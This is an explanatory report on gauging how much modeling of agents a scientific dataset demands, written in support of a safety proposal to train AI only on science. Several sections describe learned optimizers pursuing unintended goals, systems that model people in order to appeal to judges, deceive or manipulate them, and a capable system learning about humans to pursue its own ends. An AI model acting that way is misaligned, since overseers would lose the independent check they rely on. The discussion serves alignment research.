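# How to measure how much agent modeling a scientific domain demands

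## The STEM AI proposal and why agent modeling matters to it

Agent modeling means representing or computing another system's goals, beliefs or plans in order to predict something. In a standard example from developmental psychology, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box while Sally is away. When Sally comes back, she will look in the basket, which can't be predicted from the mechanics of marbles. The prediction depends on Sally's false belief, as *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?* (2025) explains. Her beliefs would not matter for predicting where the marble will stop after rolling off a table.

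Much of science resembles the rolling marble, but not all of it does. An economist who forecasts prices has to account for what buyers and sellers expect. A domain's agent-modeling demand is the amount of agent modeling a predictor needs to reach a stated accuracy on a stated dataset. This matters for a proposal by some AI safety researchers to build powerful AI systems that learn mathematics and natural science but nothing about people, partly in the hope that a system that never has to predict agents is less likely to become one. The plan only makes sense for subjects in which agents play little part, so anyone following it needs a way to identify those subjects.

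### Agents, optimizers and mesa-optimizers

An agent is a system whose behavior an observer can predict well by assuming that it pursues goals based on what it observes. Sally is an agent because an observer can predict where she will go just from knowing that she wants the marble and last saw it in the basket. The marble is not an agent, because assuming that it wants to reach the floor does not improve on the predictions from the equations of motion.

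An optimizer is a process that searches among options for one that scores well on some objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) counts planning algorithms as optimizers, since they search possible plans for ones that do well. It does not count a bottle cap, even though the cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, because the cap's designer did the searching rather than the cap itself.

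"Agent" describes how a system behaves and "optimizer" describes how it works inside, so a system can be an agent without being an optimizer. For example, Hubinger and colleagues point out that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a program can do so without any search. An opponent who assumes the program is trying to win will still predict its moves well.

A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, with an objective that may differ from the one its designers trained it on. Training a neural network is a search for parameters that score better on the training task, and it often produces only a collection of rules of thumb. But it can also produce a network that runs a search of its own, as Evan Hubinger describes in *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview. For example,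 a network that learns to solve mazes may pick up habits about when to turn left or right. It is a mesa-optimizer if it instead examines the whole maze, tries out paths and selects the best.

The danger is that such a network can keep its skill in a new setting while searching for something its designers never intended. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy case in which every door in the training mazes is red. A network that searches for doors and one that searches for red things would earn the same scores in those mazes, and would differ only in a maze with blue doors and some other red objects.

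### Training on science alone

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes a very simple proposal called STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a trained network represents and computes, to make sure that the model considers nothing outside those subjects. For example, a model that predicts how proteins fold should not represent the chemists who posed the problem.

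Hubinger did not think that this made a system safe by construction. If developers pushed performance to its limit, the best STEM AIs would probably still have goals that put them in conflict with people. A sandboxed model that considers only scientific problems could also create another model that considers other things. To deal with this, Hubinger suggested that developers could try to prevent mesa-optimizers altogether or allow only "myopic" ones, which choose an output by some fixed standard and not by its later consequences. Either condition might be easier to enforce on a model that does not model humans.

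The proposal also limits what the system can be used for. Progress on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring large economic gains and cures for major illnesses. But a STEM AI could not help researchers align later AI systems with human wishes, because the case for its safety depends on it not modeling humans. Hubinger warned that, in the worst case, it would speed up technology that makes advanced AI easier to build, without helping to solve the alignment problem. Developers have since taken the opposite approach. Most of the systems now called AI scientists are language models with search, tools and memory attached, and language models learn from human writing.

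### Two reasons to leave people out

The case for STEM AI mixes two claims. The better developed one is that a model ignorant of humans is worse at deceiving them. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) imagines an AI system that designs a transit network for a new city. Engineers run it on invented city data, and the designs look sensible and come with supporting evidence. How much this should reassure the engineers depends on whether the system models what people approve of. If it doesn't, a design that looks good is decent evidence of a good design. If it does, it may have found designs that appeal to the judges, since a bad design that looks good can be easier to produce than a good one. The engineers have then lost what Kumar and Garrabrant call an independent audit. The paper compares this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material, and whose score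 becomes a worse measure of learning as it rises.

Kumar and Garrabrant extend the point from honest error to manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of people can more easily find the mistakes they might make and the loopholes they might overlook, so a bug in it could do more harm. They also admit that it is hard to keep a system ignorant of humans, because a transit network serves human passengers and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it.

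The second claim, which Hubinger makes in a parenthesis, is that a model that has to represent agents, including people, is more likely to become an agent itself. The paper doesn't test this claim, so it is best read as a conjecture. A year earlier, Hubinger and colleagues had described a possible mechanism. They reasoned that humans often act as optimizers, so reasoning about humans will likely involve reasoning about optimization, and a system that can do this can probably reuse the same machinery to optimize for itself. Predicting a person's decision might even require running something like that person's judgment, including their motives.

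*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a fuller version for language models. Next-word prediction does not itself reward long-term planning, but a good predictor of human writing needs machinery for it because people plan for the long term. Suppose developers then train the model by rewarding helpful answers, which it at first produces by predicting a helpful person. This training may strip away most of the simulated person as unnecessary and keep the part that does the optimizing, which would then choose the model's outputs directly.

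Each step in this argument could fail. A model can predict a commuter's movements from habit alone, without any internal planning, and it is an open question whether modeling and optimizing can be distinguished at all. Kumar and Garrabrant accepted the general direction of the argument but thought the effect was small. Tasks that don't involve agents can also push a model towards search. Hubinger and colleagues note that a procedure for solving any maze can be shorter to encode than the list of turns for one long maze, so a training process that favors short programs might produce a mesa-optimizer even when there is nobody to model. Mathematics may well raise the same problem, since looking for a proof is a search. Low agent-modeling demand would therefore remove only one of the sources of risk.

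The two claims also require slightly different measurements, because deception depends on knowledge of humans in particular, while the conjecture applies to agents of any kind. For example, records of chess programs playing each other contain a lot of goal pursuit but almost nothing about human psychology.

One current research program assumes the conjecture is wrong. LawZero, the organization where the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio works on safe AI, is building a system that is meant to model people in depth while having no goals. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (the actions open to a system), and they want the first without much of the other two. They grant that agents produce language, and that a predictor trained on raw text picks up the patterns by which those agents pursue their goals.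 They propose relabeling the data so that a claim enters training as a record of who said what. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* adds the rule that training must never reward the predictor for the consequences of its outputs. If this works, a model can learn about agents without becoming one, and there is less reason to keep agents out of the training data. LawZero says its assumptions would benefit from empirical stress-testing.

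### What a system loses without human models

Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, debated the merits of avoiding human models in a recorded conversation in February 2021. Garrabrant tentatively argued that a very capable system that works only on something like physics might be significantly easier to align than one that models people, and that there was a small but real chance such systems would be enough to keep humanity safe.

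By then Garrabrant's main reason had changed since the 2019 essay and now concerned inspection. With enough work, people might learn to look inside a system and tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about humans, so an inspector could check whether the system obeyed a ban on human models. But Garrabrant saw no hope of telling a system that models humans to help them from one that models humans to manipulate them.

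Shah answered that the amount of human modeling depends mostly on the task and much less on who supplies the training feedback, and suggested rating it from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no. Garrabrant then brought up oversight, noting that when people grade each step of a system's reasoning, and not only its final answers, the grades carry information about people. Shah agreed and illustrated the point with numbers he said were made up. Step-by-step grading might multiply the human information in the system by ten in physics, but add only one percent in sales or marketing, because those tasks already involve so much information about people.

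This is a problem for STEM AI because human models are easiest to avoid in physics, but human oversight of the reasoning would also introduce the most human modeling there. Without that oversight, developers have to let the system discover its own ways of reasoning through something like an evolutionary process, and the results may be alien and hard to follow. Shah thought this was a bad trade and estimated that the approach that keeps human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work. Shah also doubted that the system would stay ignorant of people. A far more intelligent system with its own goals would have a reason to learn about the outside world, and it could quickly learn about the people in it.

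Garrabrant did not claim that the STEM route carried less risk overall. He said that the two risks differed in kind, that neither was well understood, and that researchers had neglected this one. He and Shah agreed on some practical matters, and both favored steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. When an audience member asked about decision theory, which studies agents in general rather than humans in particular, both thought that this kind of reasoning should be forbidden too, although Garrabrant found it less worrying than human modeling. He was unsure whether a system could do very powerful science without such reasoning.

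### Why "science" is too coarse a category

A rule that admits science and excludes agents needs a way to handle sciences that study agents. In a simulated fluid, the equations and starting conditions determine everything that happens, and nothing has a goal. Immune evasion is harder to classify. Viral variants that escape antibodies spread while others die out, so a forecaster can do well by asking which mutations would benefit the virus, which sounds like a question about an agent. But viruses don't plan, and natural selection does the searching, much as the designer did for the bottle cap. Economics plainly involves agents. A firm sets its price according to what it expects its rivals to do, and the rivals have expectations about the firm.

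The form of the data matters as well as the subject. Hubinger and colleagues observe that a model of humans may help to predict training data that humans generated. This applies to a collection of papers on fluid dynamics, whose thousands of authors hedge, argue and cite people they know, but not to velocity readings from a fluid simulation, which have no author.

As of December 2026, no established instrument measures how much agent modeling a scientific domain demands. Most of the nearest published work scores AI systems. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests how far one such system acts on a goal and whether its internal activations carry information about that goal. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers tests of whether language models can attribute beliefs, desires and other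 mental states. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) comes closer because it addresses how to tell whether a problem falls within a theory's domain, but it is about theories in people's minds.

Researchers could adapt five existing kinds of measurement to scientific domains, but nobody has yet validated this use. The description share is the fraction of a dataset's documents, sentences or tokens that describe agents. The goal-prediction gain is the information, in bits or nats, that a forecaster saves by predicting the data with models that assume a goal instead of models that don't. Researchers can also analyze theoretically whether the best possible predictor of the data would have to contain an optimizer. They can use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, to test whether a model that has learned the domain encodes agents'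 goals or beliefs. In transfer experiments, they can train a model on the domain and measure how much that training helps it with strategic tasks such as negotiation.

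## Specifying the domain to be scored

All five measurements need a specific body of data, and the name of a science doesn't identify one. Hubinger's STEM AI proposal names only subjects, so a developer who adopted it would still have to decide whether "biology" means protein sequences or papers about proteins.

A protein sequence is a string of letters, one for each amino acid, that nobody composed, whereas a paper about the same protein has authors who want to convince reviewers, and it describes what other researchers did and believed. One database can contain both kinds of material. UniProt, a standard collection of protein sequences, also holds notes on what the proteins do. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025), experts annotate one of its two parts by hand, and the other is annotated automatically.

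Mathematics divides in a similar way. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, built a training set of 100 million geometry theorems without using any problems written by humans. Their software drew nearly a billion random sets of premises, deduced what followed, and traced each conclusion back to the steps it needed. Nobody set out to prove a particular theorem, and most of the results lack the symmetry that mathematicians like. A mathematician writing a paper, by contrast, chooses a result worth proving, explains why it matters and guesses what readers will find obvious.

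But some machine-generated proofs are much closer to human work. *Generating Millions Of Lean Theorems With Proofs By Exploring State Transition Graphs* (2025) presents a program that produced 4.7 million theorems by exploring outwards from existing ones in Mathlib, a library that people wrote for the proof checker Lean. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, shows how much the choice of collection matters. He trained a simple model on Mathlib to predict each token (a word or symbol) from the previous four, then measured how hard other proofs were for it to predict, in bits per token (higher is harder). Unseen parts of Mathlib scored 5.15, AI-written proofs from OpenAI 7.00, and human research projects 6.67, much closer to the AI's proofs than to Mathlib. About three quarters of the gap between OpenAI's proofs and Mathlib came from the names of lemmas, hypotheses and definitions,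 so the model was mostly detecting Mathlib's house style.

### Dataset, task and target accuracy

A domain consists of a dataset, a prediction task on it and a target accuracy. The dataset needs a version as well as a name. UniRef, for example, groups UniProt's sequences by similarity at a threshold of 100, 90 or 50 percent. The 50 percent version has the fewest near-duplicates, so a model can't do as well on it by memorizing close relatives.

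The task matters because one dataset can support several. Given a UniProt entry, a model could fill in a missing amino acid or write the note about the protein's function. Writing the note means predicting what an expert would write.

The target accuracy matters because agent modeling may become useful only above a certain level of accuracy. In chess, a forecaster who knows the rules and which moves are common will guess the next move fairly often. To do much better, the forecaster probably has to work out what the player is trying to achieve, whereas predicting a fluid more accurately requires only better physics.

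Existing benchmarks show how to write such a specification. Ohana, McCabe and colleagues (2024) collected 15 terabytes of physics simulations in *The Well*. Their main task is to predict the next snapshot of a simulation from the previous four. They scale the error so that always guessing the average scores 1 and a perfect prediction scores 0. A target of 0.1 on this scale is easy for one simulation and hard for another. With at most 12 hours of training on one processor, their best network reached 0.003 on a model of shallow water covering a planet, but only 0.22 on a fluid heated from below.

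### How different sciences define an agent

Anyone scoring a domain also has to define "agent", because researchers in different fields would find agents in different datasets. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) points out that in chemistry an agent is a substance that takes part in a reaction or causes one. In economics and law, the word often means someone who acts on another person's behalf. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) contrasts this with computer science, where an agent is a program that operates autonomously, perceives its environment, adapts and pursues goals. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) also requires memory, which excludes a language model that keeps nothing from one interaction to the next.

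Biologists disagree about which organisms are agents. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) write in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* that "there is no life without agency." *Biological Agency* reserves the word for conscious organisms that strive to improve their situation, and explicitly excludes a mosquito that follows the heat of someone's body. Whether a log of mosquito flights records the behavior of agents therefore depends on which definition is used.

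The disagreement affects the mathematics too. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, compares how several fields would model a slime mold, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. Developmental biologists see clear goal-directed behavior. Cognitive scientists would probably deny that it is an agent, since it has no working memory and no mental representation of a goal. A control theorist might describe the density ρᵢ of living material in each tube of the organism with an equation:

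dρᵢ/dt = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β Σⱼ(ρⱼ − ρᵢ)

The first term pulls the density towards a set level ρᵢ*, which depends on the nutrients available, and the second evens out the density between connected tubes. The constants α and β fix the strength of the two effects. The set level looks like a goal, but a physicist could solve the equation without thinking of it that way. Slime mold data could therefore score high if the equation counts as a goal-based model and low if it doesn't.

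Hallgren thinks each field has chosen the kind of agent that suits its predictions. As an illustration, Hallgren says that economists who study human choices in strategic settings need models with memory and some strategic reasoning, while evolutionary biologists can often manage with simple reactive rules.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behavior to pursue it. An observer has to make a decision before checking any of these. Goals are especially hard to pin down, because even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having the goal of keeping it at 20 degrees. They also cite a classic result about inferring goals from behavior, which is that a reward of zero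 for everything is consistent with any behavior, since no action earns more than another.

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then belong to the observer's perspective and could not be an objective feature of a system. This matters less for scoring domains, because the score describes a prediction task and whoever publishes it can also publish the choices behind it. One such choice is to define agents by how well goals predict their behavior. This excludes the broken thermostat, since "it always outputs 20" predicts its behavior just as well without mentioning a goal. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as a possible way to choose between perspectives but leave the question open.

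A score should state how much computing power the predictor had, because the need for agent modeling can depend on it. With unlimited computing power, a forecaster might predict where Sally will look for her marble from the physics of her brain, but with a realistic amount, the forecaster has to assume that she wants it. Bourrat and Barron (2026) note in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* that biological explanations that refer to goals can be shorter and take less computation than step-by-step ones.

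### Four ways agents enter data

Agents can enter a dataset in at least four ways. This proposed division is not an established classification. Most real datasets mix several of the four, but simple examples can separate them.

A dataset describes agents if it records what they do, want or believe. For example, a ceiling camera might log the position of a robot vacuum cleaner, which heads for dirt and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. The log describes an agent, but the robot didn't write it, has no opponent and didn't evolve.

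Agents may also produce the data by choosing its words or symbols. A student's proof that there are infinitely many primes mentions no agents, but the student chose the notation and the order of the steps. Procedurally generated data has fewer traces of such choices. Kumar and Garrabrant expected an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video.

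Selection may have shaped the data. An enzyme that digests sugar can look designed because organisms with better versions left more descendants. Nobody had a goal in this process, but it still leaves a pattern that models can learn. Protein language models, for example, tend to assign a higher probability to variants that do better in laboratory tests of fitness, according to *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*.

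Lastly, opponents may be adapting to each other. Imagine a game in which two formulas each pick heads or tails. One scores when the picks match and the other when they differ, and after every round each formula shifts its odds towards the pick that would have scored. The odds keep changing in response to each other, but nothing evolves and no author picks the numbers. Anyone who has both formulas can compute the odds without assuming that either one wants to win. Outside such toy cases, opponents rarely adapt to each other without selection or an author also being involved. Chess players choose the moves that go into the record, and viruses adapt to immune systems through selection.

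### Nine reference datasets

Nine datasets cover these possibilities well enough to compare the measures. The table gives a suggested task for each one.

| Dataset | Task: predict | How agents enter | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid simulations | The next snapshot | None of the four ways | Negative control: does the score stay low when prediction is hard but involves no agents? |
| Crystal structures and energies | Energy from atomic positions | None of the four ways | Does the score also stay low for physics in another format? |
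| Machine-generated formal proofs | The proof, from premises and conclusion | Almost none | Does searching for a proof raise the score by itself? |
| Protein sequences | A missing amino acid | Selection | Does the measure mistake evolved function for a goal? |
| Virus sequences sampled over time under immune pressure | Which variants will spread | Selection, opponents | Does mutual adaptation without planning raise the score? |
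| Human-written mathematics papers | The next word or symbol | Production, some description | Do authors show up when the subject is abstract? |
| Animal movement tracks | The next position | Description, selection | Can the measure find goals without language? |
| Chess game records | The next move | Description, production, opponents | Positive control: does it detect goals and strategy in data with almost no words? |
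| Human conversation | The next words | Description, production, sometimes opponents | Positive control: does it detect beliefs and intentions? |

The fluid simulations can come from The Well, though it is safer to leave out its "active matter" simulations. Ohana and colleagues describe these as "composed of agents", meaning particles or large molecules that turn chemical energy into motion. The particles have no goals in any ordinary sense, but they do drive their own movement, which is one of the conditions Abel and colleagues list. That makes the simulations a borderline case, which a negative control should not contain.

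For crystals, *Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2024) provides more than 110 million quantum-mechanical calculations. The entries list atomic positions, energies, forces and stresses, according to *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025). Models trained on this data have predicted formation energies to within 0.02 electronvolts per atom, which provides a natural target accuracy.

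The geometry theorems from Trinh and colleagues are a good choice for the proofs because the software that generated them started from random premises. A model reproducing one of these proofs must still find steps that lead to the conclusion, so the dataset helps distinguish a measure of agent modeling from a measure of search.

Researchers influence protein sequence data by choosing what to sequence. *The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* notes that public databases contain too many proteins from laboratory organisms, pathogens and families that are easy to test. This influence is much weaker than authorship because it affects which sequences are in the database, not what they contain.

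Influenza is a suitable source of virus sequences because people's immune systems adapt to each new strain that escapes them. *Antigenic waves of virus-immune co-evolution* (Marchi, Lässig and colleagues, 2021) models this process as a wave that can keep its direction for a long time. If this model is right, a forecaster could sometimes predict the next strains by assuming that the wave will continue in the same direction, without treating the virus as an agent.

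The two positive controls, conversation and chess, differ in how much they reveal about people. A measure of agent modeling in general should score both highly, while a measure of knowledge about humans should score conversation much higher than chess. Whoever assembles the chess records should state whether people or programs played the games, because human games also contain human mistakes and habits.

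### What a usable measure must do

A usable measure must separate the controls by scoring fluids clearly below chess and conversation. It is most likely to fail by measuring how hard a domain is to predict instead of how much agent modeling it demands. On one simulated polymer solution, the best of the four networks that Ohana and colleagues tested still had an error of 0.70, not far below the error of 1 from guessing the average. A measure that simply rose with prediction error could therefore score this fluid above a predictable conversation.

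The score should also not depend on arbitrary units. Converting a fluid's speed from meters per second to kilometers per hour multiplies the raw error by 3.6 but leaves The Well's scaled error unchanged. Other arbitrary choices are harder to spot, such as how to group proof steps into kinds. Aryal found a difference of 280 bits between the mix of steps in OpenAI's proofs and the mix in Mathlib, but it would have been 316 if he had counted two nearly interchangeable arithmetic tools as separate kinds of step.

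Scores must be comparable across data types, but an error in electronvolts can't be ranked against an error in bits per word. Expressing everything in bits helps only a little, because one chess move is a single choice, while one snapshot of a fluid may have more than 100,000 grid points. Ratios work better. For example, Aryal found that random groups of Mathlib projects differed from the rest of Mathlib by about 49 bits, and that OpenAI's proofs differed from Mathlib by 5.8 times as much. He warns that the numbers would change with a different reference library.

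Target accuracies need a common scale for the same reason. One option is to set every target halfway between a naive guess and the best published predictor. For The Well's simulations of fluid layers sliding past each other, the naive guess scores 1 and the best of the four networks about 0.10, so the target would be 0.55. The best published predictor will improve, so the target needs a date.

The measure also has to take little enough compute to use before a large training run, because it is meant to help decide what goes into that run. This looks feasible for at least some kinds of data. Aryal analyzed about 36,000 AI-written theorems on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, using a random sample of 96 of OpenAI's 524 projects. Small experiments can mislead, however, because a small model may never become accurate enough for agent modeling to help it. Testing models of several sizes would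 show whether the score still rises with model size.

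## Measuring the share of training data that describes agents

The simplest of the five measurements is the description share, the fraction of a dataset that describes agents. A researcher can estimate it without training a model on the data. The researcher chooses a unit to count, writes a rule for what counts as describing an agent, labels a sample by hand, runs a classifier over the whole dataset and corrects the result for the classifier's errors. These steps are routine in text analysis.

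### Choosing a unit and a rule

The choice of unit can greatly change the result. If every paper in a fluid dynamics collection has 200 sentences, and the only one about an agent thanks a colleague for advice, then all of the documents describe agents but only 0.5% of the sentences do. The share of documents also depends on their length. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of describing an agent, a ten-sentence abstract has about a 10% chance of containing such a sentence, and a 200-sentence paper has an 87% chance.

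A language model learns to predict one token at a time, so tokens are the unit closest to what it trains on. But deciding which tokens in a sentence describe an agent is hard. In "Sally looked in the basket," "Sally" clearly does, and "looked" arguably does too. A workable compromise is to label whole sentences and weight each one by its number of tokens.

Under the inclusion rule, a sentence should count if assuming a goal helps to predict the behavior it describes. "Sally looked in the basket" counts even though it doesn't mention a goal, but "the marble rolled off the table" doesn't. "Electrons want to pair up" doesn't count either, because physicists can predict what electrons do just as well without assuming they have a goal.

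Scientific papers are harder to classify because they describe the researchers as well as the subject. Under a strict rule, "We measured the flow at ten points" counts as a description of agents, and nearly every experimental paper would contain sentences like it. A looser rule could exclude what researchers write about their own work, which would better show how much the subject itself involves agents. But a model trained on the papers has to predict those sentences too, so it seems best to publish the share under both rules.

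Two people should label the same sample independently to check that the rule is clear. The usual measure of their agreement is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always agree.

### Correcting for the classifier's errors

The hand-labeled sample also shows how often the classifier is wrong. Its sensitivity is the fraction of agent sentences that it flags, and its specificity is the fraction of other sentences that it correctly leaves alone. If θ is the true share of agent sentences, the flagged share p is

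p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

The first term covers the sentences it flags correctly and the second covers the false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to labels made by language models.

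Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 3% of the sentences in a physics dataset. The true share is then (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 sentences, the classifier flags 300, but only about 102 of those describe agents. If 60% of the sentences in a conversation dataset described agents, fewer than 2% of the same classifier's flags would be wrong. False positives therefore outnumber correct flags in the domains that a STEM AI developer would most want to use.

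The corrected figure is also uncertain because the specificity is itself an estimate. If it came from 1,000 hand-labeled sentences without agents, that source of error alone would put the 95% interval for the true share at roughly 0.2% to 2.1%. With 10,000 sentences, the interval would shrink to about 0.8% to 1.4%, but few projects label that many. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses a classifier to find similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, estimated a sensitivity of 0.871 from 70 examples and a specificity of 0.968 from 94. At that specificity, the formula gives a negative number whenever the flagged share is below 3.2%, and the researchers set such results to zero. The 3% in the physics example would therefore become an estimate of zero.

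Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checked automated customer transactions for defects and caught only about a fifth of the known kinds. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, which is almost no evidence that they were free of defects, given how much it misses. The paper also warns against measuring error rates on one unit and counting flags on another. This matters a great deal for a description share, because a classifier with a specificity of 0.98 per sentence has a 98% chance of falsely flagging at least one sentence in a 200-sentence paper with no agents in it. If one flagged sentence is enough to count a document, the classifier is almost useless for documents.

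*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. If both are 0.6, for example, the formula's denominator is 0.2, so any error in the flagged share is multiplied by five.

Prediction-powered inference is an alternative that doesn't require the classifier's sensitivity or specificity. A researcher labels a random sample from the dataset by hand and subtracts the classifier's average error on it from the flagged share. If people find agents in 11 of 1,000 sentences and the classifier flags 30, it overcounts by 1.9 percentage points, and the corrected share is again 1.1%. Chen and colleagues proved that this method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. But it needs a new hand-labeled sample for every dataset, whereas a researcher could in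 principle reuse the error rates in the Rogan–Gladen formula. Reusing them across sciences would be risky, though, because a classifier that makes few mistakes on news articles may make many more on physics papers, where particles attract, repel and compete. In practice, both methods require some labeling in each domain.

### Topic labels and blocklists

Researchers have built several tools that label text in related ways. The coarsest ones sort documents by topic. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) present WebOrganizer, which assigns each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats, such as academic writing or user reviews. They had a large language model label a sample of pages, trained much smaller classifiers to imitate it, and ran them over 200 billion tokens of web text.

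The topics are too broad to rank sciences. "Science & Technology," which made up 4.1% of the text, includes physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics and engineering, so a page about how wolves hunt would probably get the same label as a page about how crystals grow. Each page also gets only one topic, even if it covers several. Wettig and colleagues suggest that others could use their method to sort scientific papers into detailed subjects, which would help somewhat. The formats may be more useful as they are, because they roughly indicate how much of an author's voice a page contains, which is less in a table of measurements than in a personal blog, whatever the topic.

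On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small topic classifier agreed with it 93.5% of the time overall and 87.1% of the time for the topic with the lowest agreement. These figures measure agreement with another model, so they can't replace a comparison with human labels in the correction formula.

A blocklist is even simpler, since it flags any document that contains certain words. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) made one to remove discussion of AI from training data. Some terms, such as "OpenAI" and "Skynet," flagged a document on their own, while others, such as "robot," flagged it only alongside a word such as "kills" or "dangerous." The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data.

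That number probably overstates the true share of text about AI, because Tice and colleagues preferred false positives to missed documents. They designed the list to catch all 230 hand-labeled documents about misbehaving AI and similar threats while removing less than 10% of the data, so the number partly reflects their target. The list immediately flagged any document containing "transformer," the name of a common type of neural network, so it probably removed some pages about electrical transformers. If the list caught every document it should have but also flagged 5% of the others, the true share would be about 4.5%.

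A blocklist would work less well for agents in general, because text about agents has no special vocabulary. A list containing "want," "goal" and "decide" would flag a sentence about electrons that "want" to pair up, but it would miss "Sally looks in the basket," which describes an agent without using any of those words.

### AnthroScore

A better tool would take account of context. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, measured how strongly scientific papers and news headlines present technology as human. Their method finds a sentence that mentions a technology, such as "the system," and hides the mention. A language model trained to fill in missing words then estimates how likely each pronoun would be in the gap. The score of the sentence is

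A = log [P(human pronouns) / P(non-human pronouns)]

where the human pronouns include "he" and "she" and the non-human ones include "it." A score of 0 means that both kinds are equally likely. The logarithm is natural, so a score of 1 means that human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely. The score of a whole text is the average over its sentences.

To check the method, two of the researchers labeled 400 sentences as anthropomorphic or not without seeing the scores. They reached a kappa of 0.87 after two rounds. The sentences they labeled anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to have above-average scores, so the score tracks human judgment to some extent. To turn the score into a description share, someone would still have to pick a cutoff and measure the error rates there.

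The bigger problem is that AnthroScore was built to detect figurative language, which a description share should ignore. One high-scoring example describes a system that "must decide" whether to accept a computing job, and other typical verbs in high-scoring sentences include "deceive" and "plan." Electrons described as "wanting" to pair up would probably score higher than electrons described as pairing up. Yet papers on multi-agent systems had some of the lowest scores among the 50 research categories that Cheng and colleagues compared. This is probably because the study scored only mentions of technical artifacts, such as "algorithm" and "model," and not the agents that those papers study.

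A researcher could fix this by scoring every noun in a text, but other errors would appear. English speakers usually call a company "it," and often an animal too, so the method would miss many of the agents in economics and ecology. It would also count people who aren't acting as agents in any useful sense, like a man who slips on ice. Cheng and colleagues tested it only in English, where "he," "she" and "it" distinguish living beings from things.

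*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) uses AnthroScore to measure the share of computer science abstracts that are anthropomorphic, meaning that at least one sentence scores above 0. The share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024, and from just over 40% to 48% among papers on large language models. Some of the increase may reflect real change, since AI systems were taking on more tasks that involve pursuing a goal. But writers may also have become more comfortable saying that a model "understands" or "struggles," and AnthroScore can't distinguish between these explanations.

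### Labeling volition and awareness

Semantic proto-role labeling comes closest to what a description share requires. It replaces the single grammatical category of "agent" with a set of simple questions about each participant in an event. *Neural-Davidsonian Semantic Proto-role Labeling* (Rudinger, Teichert and colleagues, 2018) uses the example "The cat ate the rat." The cat caused the eating, chose to be involved and was aware of it, while the rat was aware of being eaten but didn't choose it. People answer such questions on a five-point scale, and a model learns to predict their answers.

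A reasonable approach is to count a sentence as describing an agent if any participant has volition or awareness. A rule based only on volition could miss a sentence such as "Sally believes the marble is in the basket", which involves awareness but not obviously any choice.

This method is also the most likely to handle figurative language correctly, because a person who reads about electrons that "want" to pair up will presumably say that the electrons didn't choose anything. There is little evidence on this. Rudinger and colleagues examined 80 cases where their model and an older one disagreed about volition, and only six used a verb metaphorically.

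The model built by Rudinger and colleagues had an F1 score, which combines precision (the fraction of flags that are correct) with sensitivity, of 88.1 out of 100 for volition and 89.9 for awareness. These scores would not hold for physics. About a third of the examples in the data used to develop the model involved volition. If precision and sensitivity were both 0.88 on such data, the specificity would be about 0.94. At the same error rates, about 87% of the model's flags would be wrong on text where only 1% of examples involve volition.

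Adding a new question, however, takes fairly little training data. In tests on two properties, Rudinger and colleagues achieved most of the full performance with a quarter of the training examples, and needed even fewer when the model learned the other properties at the same time. A researcher could therefore add a question such as "Was this participant pursuing a goal?" without starting over.

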